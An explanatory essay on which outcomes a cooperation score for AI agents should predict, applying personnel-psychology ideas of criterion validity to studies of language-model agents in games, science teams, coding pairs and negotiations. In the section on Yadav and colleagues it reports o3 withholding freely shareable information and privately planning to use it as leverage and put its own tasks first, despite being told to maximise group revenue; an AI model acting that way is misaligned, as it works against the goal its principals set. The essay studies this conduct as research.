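# Choosing the outcomes that a cooperation score for AI agents should predict

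## What a criterion is and how one goes wrong

A cooperation score is a number meant to measure how cooperative an AI agent is. An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It may buy supplies, negotiate a price or share a coding job with other agents. The agent or person it deals with is its counterpart. Researchers usually get the score by having agents play simple games or act out simulated dealings, which are inexpensive to run and can be repeated. The score is useful only so far as it predicts something about dealings outside the test.

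A criterion is the outcome that a test score should predict, and people judge the test by how well it predicts that outcome. A cooperation score has many possible criteria: the team finishes its job, both parties gain, the deal closes, nobody cheats, outsiders come to no harm, people find the agent cooperative, or the agent behaves well regardless of the result. These do not always occur together, so the choice of criterion affects which agents look good and which tests look accurate. Personnel psychologists, who study how to select and assess workers, have argued about the same choice for about a century, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

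### From a game to a validity coefficient

Many cooperation scores are based on two games. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) has language models play the game repeatedly. Its main measure is the cooperation rate, roughly the share of moves on which they cooperate. It also measures one-shot cooperation, which is the probability that an agent cooperates with a player it knows nothing about and will never meet again.

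The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) gave language models a version in which each player divides 10 tokens among a private account, a pool for its own group and a global pool for all ten players. The global pool multiplies its tokens by 1.5 and splits them equally among the ten players, so each token put there returns only 0.15 to the giver. The group pool doubles its tokens and splits them within the group, which also returns less to the giver than it put in. Keeping everything is therefore the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. At the Pareto optimum, where no player can gain unless another loses, the players give to the group pool. The score is the average contribution to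 that pool.

To validate such a score, a researcher tests a number of agents, then observes the same agents in the kind of interaction that matters and correlates their scores with the outcomes. Kumar and colleagues did this with 41 models. They scored the models in six games, then set them to work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted how good the reports were. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how people evaluate AI agents, uses the term predictive criterion validity for whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. It holds that success on benchmarks and value in deployment are still "systematically disconnected".

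The correlation between test score and criterion is called the validity coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), part of a study of how the US military measures job performance, gives an invented example of 400 people. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 turn out unacceptable at the job and 2 superior. Of the 100 with high scores, 2 turn out unacceptable and 15 superior. The 200 with middle scores fall in between. With the levels of performance numbered from 1 to 4 and the test scores from 1 to 3, the correlation is .40, which would not be unusual in practice. A coefficient of that size is useful for choosing many agents, but it is a weak guide to any single agent. In the example, more than half of the high scorers are merely adequate at the job.

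These calculations all assume that the criterion is valid. According to the National Research Council, what a validation study implies depends first on whether the criterion is valid and accepted, and only secondarily on the strength of the correlation.

### The criterion problem

Early in the twentieth century, employers had little trouble finding criteria, because they had high accident rates and high turnover and wanted tests that would predict both. According to Gottfredson's *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (1991), psychologists had run hundreds of validity studies by the middle of the century, and it was becoming clear that they had taken far more care over the tests than over the outcomes the tests were meant to predict. The Second World War had made the problem urgent, because the US Army Air Forces needed to sort recruits into pilots, navigators and bombardiers.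 Thorndike's report on the methods of that programme, *Problems and Techniques* (1947), has a chapter on criteria, with relevance, reliability and freedom from bias as the headings for evaluating them. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor complained that psychologists treated validation almost as a trade mark of their profession but put little effort into how to construct a criterion.

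The central idea is the ultimate criterion, which Thorndike's 1949 textbook defined as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" (quoted by the National Research Council). *Study of the Literature on Criteria* (1952), from the US Army's Adjutant General's Office, adds that this goal is usually multiple and complex, that people often state it in terms that can't be quantified, and that they settle it on rational grounds. In other words, they have to argue for it, since no data could establish it. For an AI agent that buys and sells, the ultimate criterion would include everything that its principal and the other people affected have reason to want from its dealings, including consequences that nobody records. Actual measures are stand-ins for the ultimate criterion, and some of them (Thorndike's immediate and intermediate criteria) are available sooner than others.

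Researchers can check a test against a criterion, but Gottfredson notes that they generally have no higher measure against which to check the criterion itself. If they know how well a test correlates with the outcome, they have some idea of the test's worth even before they understand quite what it measures. To judge a criterion, they have to work out what it really measures and then decide whether that serves the goal. In practice, researchers have often used whatever measure was most available, and Gottfredson thought that a remark the psychologist Robert Wherry made in 1957 still described the field: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully".

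Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed work since 1917 and described the field's shift from "brute prediction", where a high correlation was the main aim, towards validating the criteria themselves. They also noted a growing recognition that people judge performance from several perspectives and with competing values. This matters for cooperation because it involves at least two parties, who may want different things.

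### Four ways to describe a criterion

Relevance is the overlap between the measured criterion and the ultimate one. For an administrative assistant, typing quality and client handling are relevant, but good looks are not. Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* defines relevance as the percentage of variance in the ultimate criterion that the measured criterion accounts for. Nobody has scores on the ultimate criterion, so this percentage can't be computed and relevance remains a matter of judgement.

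Criterion deficiency is the part of the outcome we care about that the measured criterion leaves out. The US armed services long validated their aptitude tests against training grades, which were credible and easy to obtain. The National Research Council observes that these grades rest mostly on written tests and so may leave out skill at handling equipment, which the job can depend on.

Criterion contamination is the opposite fault, in which part of the measured criterion has nothing to do with what one cares about. Sales totals are the classic example, since a mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a good one with a poor territory. Gottfredson recounts that critics objected to sales figures because they reflect working conditions outside the worker's control, and also because they cover only part of the job, so one measure can have both faults. A selling agent's revenue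 is contaminated in the same way, because it depends on how wealthy and shrewd the agent's counterparts are.

A criterion is unreliable when repeated measurements of the same thing disagree. *Evaluating Criterion* gives the example of a hypothetical typist whose measured speed is 40 words a minute, then 110, 50, 90 and 76. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the typist is good or bad. Brown counts such random error as a form of contamination. Separating it from systematic contamination is more useful, because random error tends to weaken a validity coefficient, whereas systematic contamination can strengthen it.

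*Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychology, lists the four entries in Brogden and Taylor's own classification: deficiency, contamination, scale unit bias (a step at one point of the scale is worth more than a step at another) and distortion (combining several elements with the wrong weights). Distortion can occur only in a criterion that adds outcomes together.

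A criterion that was sound in a study can also deteriorate once people start to act on it. Workers and supervisors may not care about a rating collected for research, but they have reason to game it when pay depends on it. Gottfredson cites a finding that scores on the same performance measure were sometimes uncorrelated when collected once for research and once for appraisal. A developer could damage a published criterion in a similar way by training agents to do well on it.

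### What unreliability does to the coefficient

The effect of random error has an exact form, the attenuation formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in a measure that comes from true differences between agents, with the rest coming from error. The formula follows from assuming that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Such errors don't change the covariance between score and criterion, but they increase the standard deviation of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the errors bring it closer to zero.

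Suppose that the true correlation between cooperativeness in games and some later outcome is .50, that the score has a reliability of .80, and that the criterion has a reliability of .50. The expected observed correlation is then .50 × √(.80 × .50), or about .32. More rounds of the game might raise the score's reliability to .95, which would increase the expected correlation to about .34. Raising the criterion's reliability to .80 instead would increase it to .40. Games are easy to repeat (Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations per model), so in a study like this one, extra effort would help more if it went into measuring the criterion, through more observed interactions per agent or, where the outcome is somebody's opinion, more raters.

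A researcher who knows both reliabilities can reverse the formula and divide .32 by √.40 to recover .50. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives such corrections but warns against using the corrected figure to predict one variable from another. The .50 describes a relationship between two error-free quantities, but someone choosing an agent has only the noisy score.

Gottfredson points out that with a large enough sample, a less reliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a more reliable one, provided that both measure the same kind of performance. Unreliability lowers all the correlations together, so their order stays the same. Sample size matters for AI, where a study may have only a few dozen models to compare and chance can easily reorder two tests of similar merit.

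### Why contamination can raise the coefficient and deficiency leaves no trace

Contamination can raise or lower a validity coefficient, depending on whether the contaminating factor also affects the test score. Suppose that selling agents' revenue is the sum of two uncorrelated parts with equal variance. One part comes from cooperative dealing, which the score should predict, and the other from persuasive writing, which is contamination. The validity coefficient against revenue is then the sum of the score's correlations with the two parts, divided by √2.

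Suppose agents in one game exchange only numbers, and the game's score correlates .45 with cooperative dealing and 0 with persuasive writing. Its correlation with revenue is then .45 / 1.41, or .32, so contamination has hidden part of a real relationship. In a second game the agents chat. A persuasive agent talks the others into cooperating, and its own cooperation rate rises along with theirs. Suppose this game's score correlates only .30 with cooperative dealing but .50 with persuasive writing. Its correlation with revenue is then .80 / 1.41, or .57. The chat game predicts revenue much better even though it is the worse test of cooperation.

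Brogden and Taylor identified this danger in 1950. According to Gottfredson, they argued that bias in the criterion affects which tests a researcher selects only when it is correlated with the tests. The National Research Council quotes a later warning from the psychometrician Lee Cronbach that a faulty criterion may make one test look more valid than it is and another less valid. The most obvious way for bias to become correlated with a test is for the test scores to influence the criterion. SIOP describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top test score and then rates the employee's work with that in mind. Similarly, if a company sent its highest-scoring agents to its easiest customers, the score would predict revenue even if the games measured nothing.

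Deficiency works differently, because a validity coefficient is calculated from the test scores and the measured criterion, and these data do not include whatever the criterion omits. Suppose that the ultimate criterion consists of a measured part and an omitted part, again unrelated and equal in spread, and that the score correlates .40 with the measured part. The score's correlation with the whole is .57 if it also correlates .40 with the omitted part, and zero if it correlates −.40 with that part. The study yields .40 in both cases. Brogden and Taylor's rule, which the National Research Council repeats, is that deficiency is most serious when the missing elements are related to whatever the test measures, but the study's data cannot show whether they are.

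The two faults therefore call for different precautions. A researcher who suspects contamination can measure the suspected contaminant and adjust for it, much as Kumar and colleagues checked that their game scores still predicted report quality after controlling for general ability and other factors. Adjusting existing data won't reveal a deficiency, so someone has to think of the missing part and then measure it.

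### Two deals

A negotiation between a buyer and a seller over a delivery illustrates the choice of criterion. A standard delivery is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. These figures are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept, so any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off. A fast delivery is worth 120 to the buyer and costs the seller 70, but it produces waste that costs a neighbour 30. This loss is a third-party harm because the neighbour has no part in the negotiation.

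In Deal A the parties agree on fast delivery at a price of 115, and in Deal B they agree on standard delivery at a price of 80. The joint surplus is what the parties gain together compared with no deal.

| Criterion | Deal A (fast, 115) | Deal B (standard, 80) | Better deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal completed | yes | yes | tie |
| Seller's gain | 45 | 20 | A |
| Buyer's gain | 5 | 20 | B |
| Joint surplus | 50 | 40 | A |
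| Joint surplus minus third-party harm | 20 | 40 | B |

The rankings disagree even though the figures in the table contain no measurement error. A researcher might test many selling agents and find that every negotiation ends in one of these two deals, and that agents with higher cooperation scores reach Deal B more often. If the criterion is joint surplus, the validity coefficient is negative and the score appears to predict worse outcomes. Subtracting the neighbour's loss from the surplus makes the coefficient positive. If the criterion is completed deals, the coefficient cannot be computed, because every negotiation ended in a deal and so the outcome doesn't vary.

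## The case for judging cooperation by what the team gets done

The buyer and seller in the last example wanted different prices, so any measure of success had to take a side or add the two sides together. This is much less of a problem when agents share a goal. If several agents have to analyse a dataset and write it up, everyone involved wants a good report, and cooperation is valuable because it helps produce one. On this view, the criterion should be task success, and a cooperation score is good if teams of high-scoring agents get more work done or do it better.

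A habit that looks cooperative but never improves a result, such as thanking a teammate for every message, is hardly worth selecting for. Judging by results also leaves agents free to coordinate in ways that no observer would have thought to reward. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) judges pairs of agents by their results on 652 programming tasks. Each agent gets a different feature to add to the same software, and the features usually affect overlapping code. The agents work on separate machines but can message each other. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. The agents may redivide the work, since only the merged code counts. Some merges failed because the two agents had formatted their code differently, so Khatua and colleagues trained a small model to repair such clashes, removing what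 personnel psychologists call contamination of the criterion.

Results of this kind are easy to score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines an outcome as the final state of the environment. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A program can check this quickly and objectively over many runs, which also makes the criterion more reliable. But the check can be too narrow. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test allowed for.

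Sometimes a single result is enough to show that a team succeeded, even if we don't know how well its members cooperated. In *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, Conover (2026) reported that OpenAI had put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the solution along with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But the proof is poor evidence of how well the agents cooperated, because it would be just as valid if a few of them had done all the useful work.

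### Six games and four science tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in games and then in teams. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Besides the public goods game, they played five others, normally with ten players in two groups of five.

- In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10. It earns twice the lowest effort that anyone chose, minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10, but a single player who chooses 0 leaves the others with a loss. The score is average effort.
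- In the common-pool game, each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever remains triples, and the ten players share it equally. Taking a token therefore gains a player 1 and costs it 0.3, so each does best by taking 10. If all of them do that they end up with 10 each, whereas they would have had 30 each by taking nothing. The score is average extraction, so a low score is the cooperative one.
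- A variant of the common-pool game adds sanctions. After seeing what the others took, a player can spend 1 token to cost a member of its own group 2.
- In the collective-risk game, the players have ten rounds to contribute 100 tokens between them. If they fall short, there is a 50% chance that they all lose their savings. An equal share comes to one token per player per round, and the score is the average contribution.
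- The O-Ring game takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each player withdraws up to 10 units from a shared pool of 200, at its own expense, to build the quality of its work. A team's output is the product of its members' qualities, scaled down as the pool empties. If both teams' output reaches a threshold, every player earns 20, less what it withdrew. The score is average withdrawal.

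The same models then worked as science teams. In each run, four teams of two or three agents took turns to prepare the data, build a model, evaluate it and write the report. The four tasks were explaining changes in animal populations, finding anomalies in sensor readings, finding biomarkers that predict how patients respond to treatment, and mapping a resource across an area. Kumar and colleagues generated the datasets, so they knew what a correct report should contain. The four teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, which paid for every model response. If the money ran out, the report stayed unfinished. The researchers varied the task, the budget, how much of it the agents could see, the team size and the prompt. Counting each model separately, they ran 3,473 conditions, usually five times each.

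A language model graded the reports on three criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is whether a report gives the true findings, quality is the rigour of its methods and presentation, and completeness is how many of the seven required sections have real content.

The games are practical because they are fast. One pass through all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run. About 20 simulations per game were enough for a stable score. A company could screen many models with the games and try only the best in full teams, if the games predict the right outcomes.

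### The verdict changes with the outcome

Kumar and colleagues ran one regression for each criterion, with all six game scores and measures of the models' general ability as predictors. Each coefficient below is the expected change in the outcome when a model scores one standard deviation higher on one game and the same on everything else.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
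| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (interval includes zero) |
| Common-pool extraction with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods contribution | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

High effort in the weakest-link game goes with slightly more accurate reports, but also with lower quality and completeness. Restraint in the common-pool game goes with more accurate reports but much lower quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because models that grab resources produce more output at every stage. Higher contributions in the public goods game, the most familiar measure of cooperation in the set, go with better quality but less accurate and less complete reports. Depending on the outcome chosen, someone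 could use this table to argue that cooperative models make better teams or that they make worse ones.

The two largest coefficients for quality need particular care. They are +0.651 for common-pool extraction and −0.520 for extraction in the same game with sanctions. Taken literally, they imply that if a model extracted one standard deviation more without sanctions and no more with them, its report would move almost two thirds of the way along the quality scale. Kumar and colleagues conclude from the contrast that a model's response to the threat of punishment is what matters. They may be right, but regressions also tend to produce large coefficients of opposite sign when two predictors are nearly duplicates. A model one standard deviation higher on both would have an expected quality only 0.13 higher.

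It is unclear whether O-Ring withdrawal measures cooperation, although it looks like the safest predictor because it is the only score with the same sign on all three outcomes. Team output is a product, so a player who withdraws nothing reduces it to zero. If all ten players withdraw 5, each team's output is about 23 and the project fails, because the threshold is 50. If they all withdraw 6, output is about 54 and the project succeeds. The best joint choice is therefore 6, while the selfish choice is 0. Withdrawing more would be more cooperative for a model that averages 3 but wasteful for one that averages 8, and a negative coefficient does not distinguish these cases.

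The table's precision is also doubtful. The main analysis jointly estimates the models' game behaviour and its relation to the reports, so the report data can influence the estimates of game behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the two in separate steps, most of the results held, but the coefficient of common-pool extraction on quality shrank to +0.418. The coefficient of weakest-link effort on completeness shrank from −0.096 to −0.022, with an interval that included zero. A more basic limit is that game scores are measured per model, and there were only 41 models. The regression has no term for other traits specific to each model, so it treats the 3,473 conditions as more independent than they are, and its intervals are probably too narrow.

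None of the three criteria measures how the agents treated one another. In the science tasks, an agent could ask another team to redo its work from scratch, using up much of the common budget. It could also ignore a message or leave the hard part to whoever came next. None of this would lower the grade if the report still turned out well. Kumar and colleagues did count cooperative and self-interested phrases in the teams' discussions, and found no statistically significant relationship between those counts and how cooperatively a model had played the games. Counting phrases is a crude method, so this is weak evidence that the games failed to predict how agents treat one another, but the three criteria can't show that the games did predict it.

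### Ability as a contaminant

A capable model may play the games well because it understands the rules, and produce good reports because it can program. Its game score would then predict the quality of its reports even if cooperation had nothing to do with either. Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is for. A manager who only wants good reports has no reason to care whether they come from ability or cooperation. But anyone who plans to use the number as a cooperation score when the agent negotiates with strangers needs to know that it measures more than ability.

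Suppose that agents differ in cooperativeness, T, and in ability, C. The two are independent, and both are standardised to have a variance of 1. The score and the outcome are standardised too, and depend on both traits:

score = 0.6T + 0.6C + error

outcome = 0.5T + 0.7C + error

The errors are unrelated to each other and to the traits. Since T and C are independent, the correlation is the sum of what each contributes:

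r = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.30 + 0.42 = 0.72

A validity coefficient of 0.72 would be remarkable in personnel selection, but 0.42 of it comes from ability. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains among agents of equal ability. The score correlates 0.6 with ability and the outcome 0.7, so

partial r = (0.72 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.30 / 0.571 ≈ 0.53

The relationship is still substantial because the score partly reflects cooperativeness. But choosing between tests by their raw correlation with task success would be a mistake, because it can favour a test that doesn't measure cooperation. If two tests had as much signal as this one, with the traits accounting for 72% of the variance in the score, a test that measured only ability would correlate 0.59 with task success, while one that measured only cooperativeness would correlate 0.42.

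Ability can also hide a real relationship. Kumar and colleagues noticed that some of their smallest models chose nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game. The same models took nearly everything from the common pool and contributed eight or nine times an equal share in the collective-risk game. They seem to have gone to extremes whatever the rules were, and so to have scored high in the weakest-link game because they didn't understand it. If ability lowers the score in this way, so that the score is 0.6T − 0.6C + error, the correlation with the outcome becomes 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. A higher score then predicts a worse outcome, even though cooperation helps the team as much as before.

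### What the benchmark controls can remove

Kumar and colleagues addressed this problem by controlling for model size, for whether the model was a "thinking" version that reasons at length before it answers, and for scores on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), IFEval (following instructions) and MATH-500 (mathematics). In effect, they compared models that were alike in these respects, and the game scores still predicted the reports. This rules out the simplest objection, that the games merely rank models in the same order as ordinary benchmarks. The researchers concluded that cooperative disposition is a separate property, "not reducible to general ability", although they describe the result as a predictive association and make no claim about causes.

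The controls can't fully support that conclusion, because a benchmark measures ability imperfectly and controlling for it leaves some of the effect of ability behind. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 days the two correlated .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, left a partial correlation of .33 that was still statistically significant. A careless analyst would have wrongly concluded that ice cream sales predict drownings even after accounting for the heat.

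The same thing can happen with a fairly reliable benchmark. Take the test above that measures only ability and correlates 0.59 with the outcome. If a researcher controls for ability with a benchmark of reliability .80, this removes only four fifths of that correlation, and the partial correlation is about 0.23 instead of zero. With 41 models and one observation of each, a correlation of that size is indistinguishable from chance. But Westfall and Yarkoni show that false findings of this kind become more common as the sample grows, because leftover confounding is easier to detect in a larger sample. Kumar and colleagues' regression allows for measurement error in the game scores but treats the benchmark scores as exact, and here the error in the benchmark scores causes the false findings.

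Even a perfectly reliable benchmark might measure the wrong ability. The science teams had to write Python, use tools, read files from other teams and finish before the money ran out. A model can be good at mathematics questions and poor at all of these. Each model's score on the same science tasks when working alone would have been a closer control than any of the benchmarks.

Controlling for ability could also discard part of what the score should measure. Larger models played closer to the joint optimum in the games, possibly because cooperating takes some understanding of what others need. If so, cooperativeness and ability overlap, and controlling for one removes some of the other. The worked example avoids this problem only because it assumes the two traits are independent.

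One result in the study does not depend on statistical controls. Prompting the agents to consider what others were thinking, without changing the underlying model, brought their play in the games closer to the joint optimum. In the science tasks, this prompting raised completeness slightly (+0.023) but had no credible effect on accuracy or quality. If cooperative play and good reports came from one disposition, we might expect a larger effect. However, the prompt may not have changed how the agents worked together on the longer task, since Kumar and colleagues detected no change in how the agents passed work to one another in matched runs.

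### Separating unwillingness from inability

An experiment can do some of what regression cannot. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports one in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who has each piece. Agents can make as many requests as they like, and an agent that sends a piece also keeps it. Every agent is told to maximise the whole group's revenue, but a displayed tally credits each completed task to the agent that submitted it, so sending information neither raises nor lowers the sender's own tally.

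The obvious best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, answer every request and submit each task when it is ready. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, and o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model, completed 50%. Task success alone cannot explain the difference, because a group can fail when its members don't share or when they fail to ask for the right things or submit on time.

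Yadav and colleagues therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks, so a poor result should indicate a lack of cooperation. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so a poor result should indicate a lack of competence. The table gives the results for five of their eight models as a percentage of the 204 tasks, rounded to whole numbers.

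| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash best show why the choice of criterion matters. Without intervention, they completed fairly similar numbers of tasks, so judging them by team output would give them similar ratings. But GPT-5-mini performed nearly perfectly once it no longer had to rely on copies of itself for answers, while Gemini-2.5-Flash answered readily but was poor at asking and submitting. A company choosing an agent to work with other firms' agents would have good reason to treat them differently.

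Other evidence supports the diagnosis that o3 was unwilling to cooperate. The agents recorded private thoughts before acting, and 39% of o3's contained language about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. One reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", even though senders in this game keep a copy of what they send. When Yadav and colleagues gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy also raised its output, by 83%, so o3 may have done poorly partly because it had not worked out what cooperation required.

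The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system automated its requests, which it had been making itself, and a constant reluctance to share can't explain a fall. Only 0.1% of its private thoughts contained the kind of language that was common in o3's. With requests automated, o3-mini still answered 76.5% of them, but it submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95.4%. It therefore failed at execution in the condition that was meant to isolate cooperation, perhaps because the automatic requests distracted it.

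Yadav and colleagues also report that capability does not predict performance in this task. The models' output had a correlation of .16 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. With eight models, all from 2025, the 95% interval runs from roughly −.6 to .8. The more capable o3 did worse than o3-mini, but the study cannot show whether capability generally helps or hurts.

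### Comparing a team with one agent

A simpler way to remove the effect of ability from the outcome is to give the same work to a single agent and measure how much worse two agents do when they have to share it. In *CooperBench*, pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of tasks, around half the rate of one agent that built both features by itself. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and also found that models that did well alone did reliably worse when paired with an identical copy. Solo performance still helps predict how well a model does in a pair. In *MECoBench* (2026), a test in simulated physical environments, models that did better on their own generally did better in pairs, although InternVL3.5 worked well alone and struggled to cooperate.

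For *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model can usually solve when it has all the information. They then split the information between two copies of the model and let them talk. The tax is the single model's score minus the pair's score. Across 11 models, it shrank steadily as capability rose, and the weakest models lost about half of what they could achieve alone. Pairs that failed tended to state things that neither had been told, leave questions unasked, skip combining what they knew, and accept an answer without checking it. Telling the models to avoid these four habits recovered about 38% of the loss.

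This difference can make weak models look like good partners, because a model that can hardly do the work alone has a score with little room to fall. The Qwen models in *CooperBench* had smaller gaps than GPT-5 for this reason, not because they were better partners. Sun and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing easy puzzles and by also reporting the loss as a share of the single model's score.

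Subtracting solo performance also removes only the ability to solve the problem. The difference still depends on both how well the agents explain, ask and check and how willing they are to help. This may be why Sun and colleagues found that capable models lose less by working together, while Yadav and colleagues found no clear advantage for them. In Sun and colleagues' split puzzles, both agents need the same answer, so neither has an apparent reason to hold back, and most of the loss comes from poor communication. In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing task, giving an answer added only to another agent's tally. More capable models may well communicate better without being more willing to help.

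## The case for joint gains and completed deals

o3 was clearly being uncooperative when it withheld information that it could have shared at no loss to itself. Dealings between agents of different principals are usually harder to judge, because their interests partly conflict. A buyer's agent that paid whatever the seller asked would be failing its own principal. But both sides can want to find the gains that a deal makes possible and not waste them, so economists look for cooperation there. On this view, a cooperation score should predict joint surplus.

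A researcher who measures joint surplus doesn't have to take a side. The standard delivery in the earlier example yields a surplus of 40 at any price, since the price only moves money from one party to the other. Joint surplus also fits the reason people use agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people want the gas grill an agent helps them buy and don't enjoy watching it compile price lists. They also expect agents to make many more trades worthwhile by cutting transaction costs, such as those of finding a partner and negotiating terms. Each of those extra trades would add to joint surplus.

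### Finding the gains

Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on how fast the goods arrive and how early the buyer pays. With slow delivery and late payment, each gains 10 compared with no deal. Fast delivery would add 30 to the buyer's gain and take 10 from the seller's. Early payment would add 25 to the seller's gain and take 5 from the buyer's.

| Agreement | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint surplus |
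|---|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery, late payment | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Halfway on both issues | 22.5 | 17.5 | 40 |
| Fast delivery, late payment | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Slow delivery, early payment | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Fast delivery, early payment | 35 | 25 | 60 |

The seller cares less about delivery and the buyer cares less about payment, so both do better if each gives way on that issue than if they meet halfway on both. The halfway agreement is therefore not Pareto efficient, even though it looks cooperative.

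Pareto efficiency alone is a weak test. If the price is fixed, fast delivery with late payment is Pareto efficient even though the seller gains nothing, because any change would leave the buyer worse off. It is no longer efficient once the parties can adjust the price. The seller could pay the buyer 10 in return for early payment, leaving the buyer with 45 and the seller with 15, and both would prefer that. When money can change hands freely, only the agreement with the largest surplus is efficient. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) generalizes this idea. The surplus still available in a market is the most money that someone could take out of it while reallocating the goods so that nobody ends up worse off than before. In the example, that amount is 60 before any deal and 20 after the parties have met halfway.

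To compare negotiations of different sizes, researchers divide what the parties achieved by what they could have achieved:

share of surplus realised = (S(outcome) − S(no deal)) / (S(best) − S(no deal))

S is the total value to the parties. The halfway agreement realises 40/60, or 67%, of the available surplus.

Frequent concessions don't necessarily raise this share. Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990), in *Tactical Behavior and Negotiation Outcomes*, studied pairs of human negotiators and found that about 40% of their offers were systematic concessions. The proportion of these offers was unrelated to the efficiency of the agreement, but sharing information did appear to make agreements more efficient. A game that scores agents on how much they give away could therefore predict surplus poorly.

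Joint surplus also differs from winning. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes research on which of five leading models comes out ahead when two agents bargain, and why. Yale's announcement does not name the models or the winner, but we would learn little about joint gains even from a clear winner. When two agents haggle over a single price, whatever one gains the other loses. A model could come out ahead without adding to the total, or could reduce the total by holding out so long that deals collapse.

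### Why completed deals are a poor substitute

A completed deal is the easiest outcome to log because a marketplace records it automatically, whereas calculating surplus requires knowing what each side would have accepted. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents acting for about seventy people closed 186 deals in a week, but that count alone doesn't show how many were worth making.

Whether an agent should close a deal depends on whether the buyer's reservation value is above the seller's. Suppose the seller's cost is 60.

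| | Buyer's value is 100 (gain possible) | Buyer's value is 50 (no gain possible) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agree | Right, at a price between 60 and 100 | Wrong: at least one side loses, and together they lose 10 |
| The agents walk away | Wrong: they forgo a surplus of 40 | Right |

A criterion of completed deals gives full credit for both cells in the top row and none for either in the bottom row. It therefore rewards bad deals and penalises agents for refusing them. Suppose there are 100 negotiations, and a deal would yield a surplus of 40 in each of 70 of them but lose the parties 20 in each of the other 30. One agent closes all 100 deals. Another closes 63 of the 70 good ones and refuses all 30 bad ones. The first agent has a completion rate of 100% and a total surplus of 2,200, while the second has a completion rate of 63% but a surplus of 2,520.

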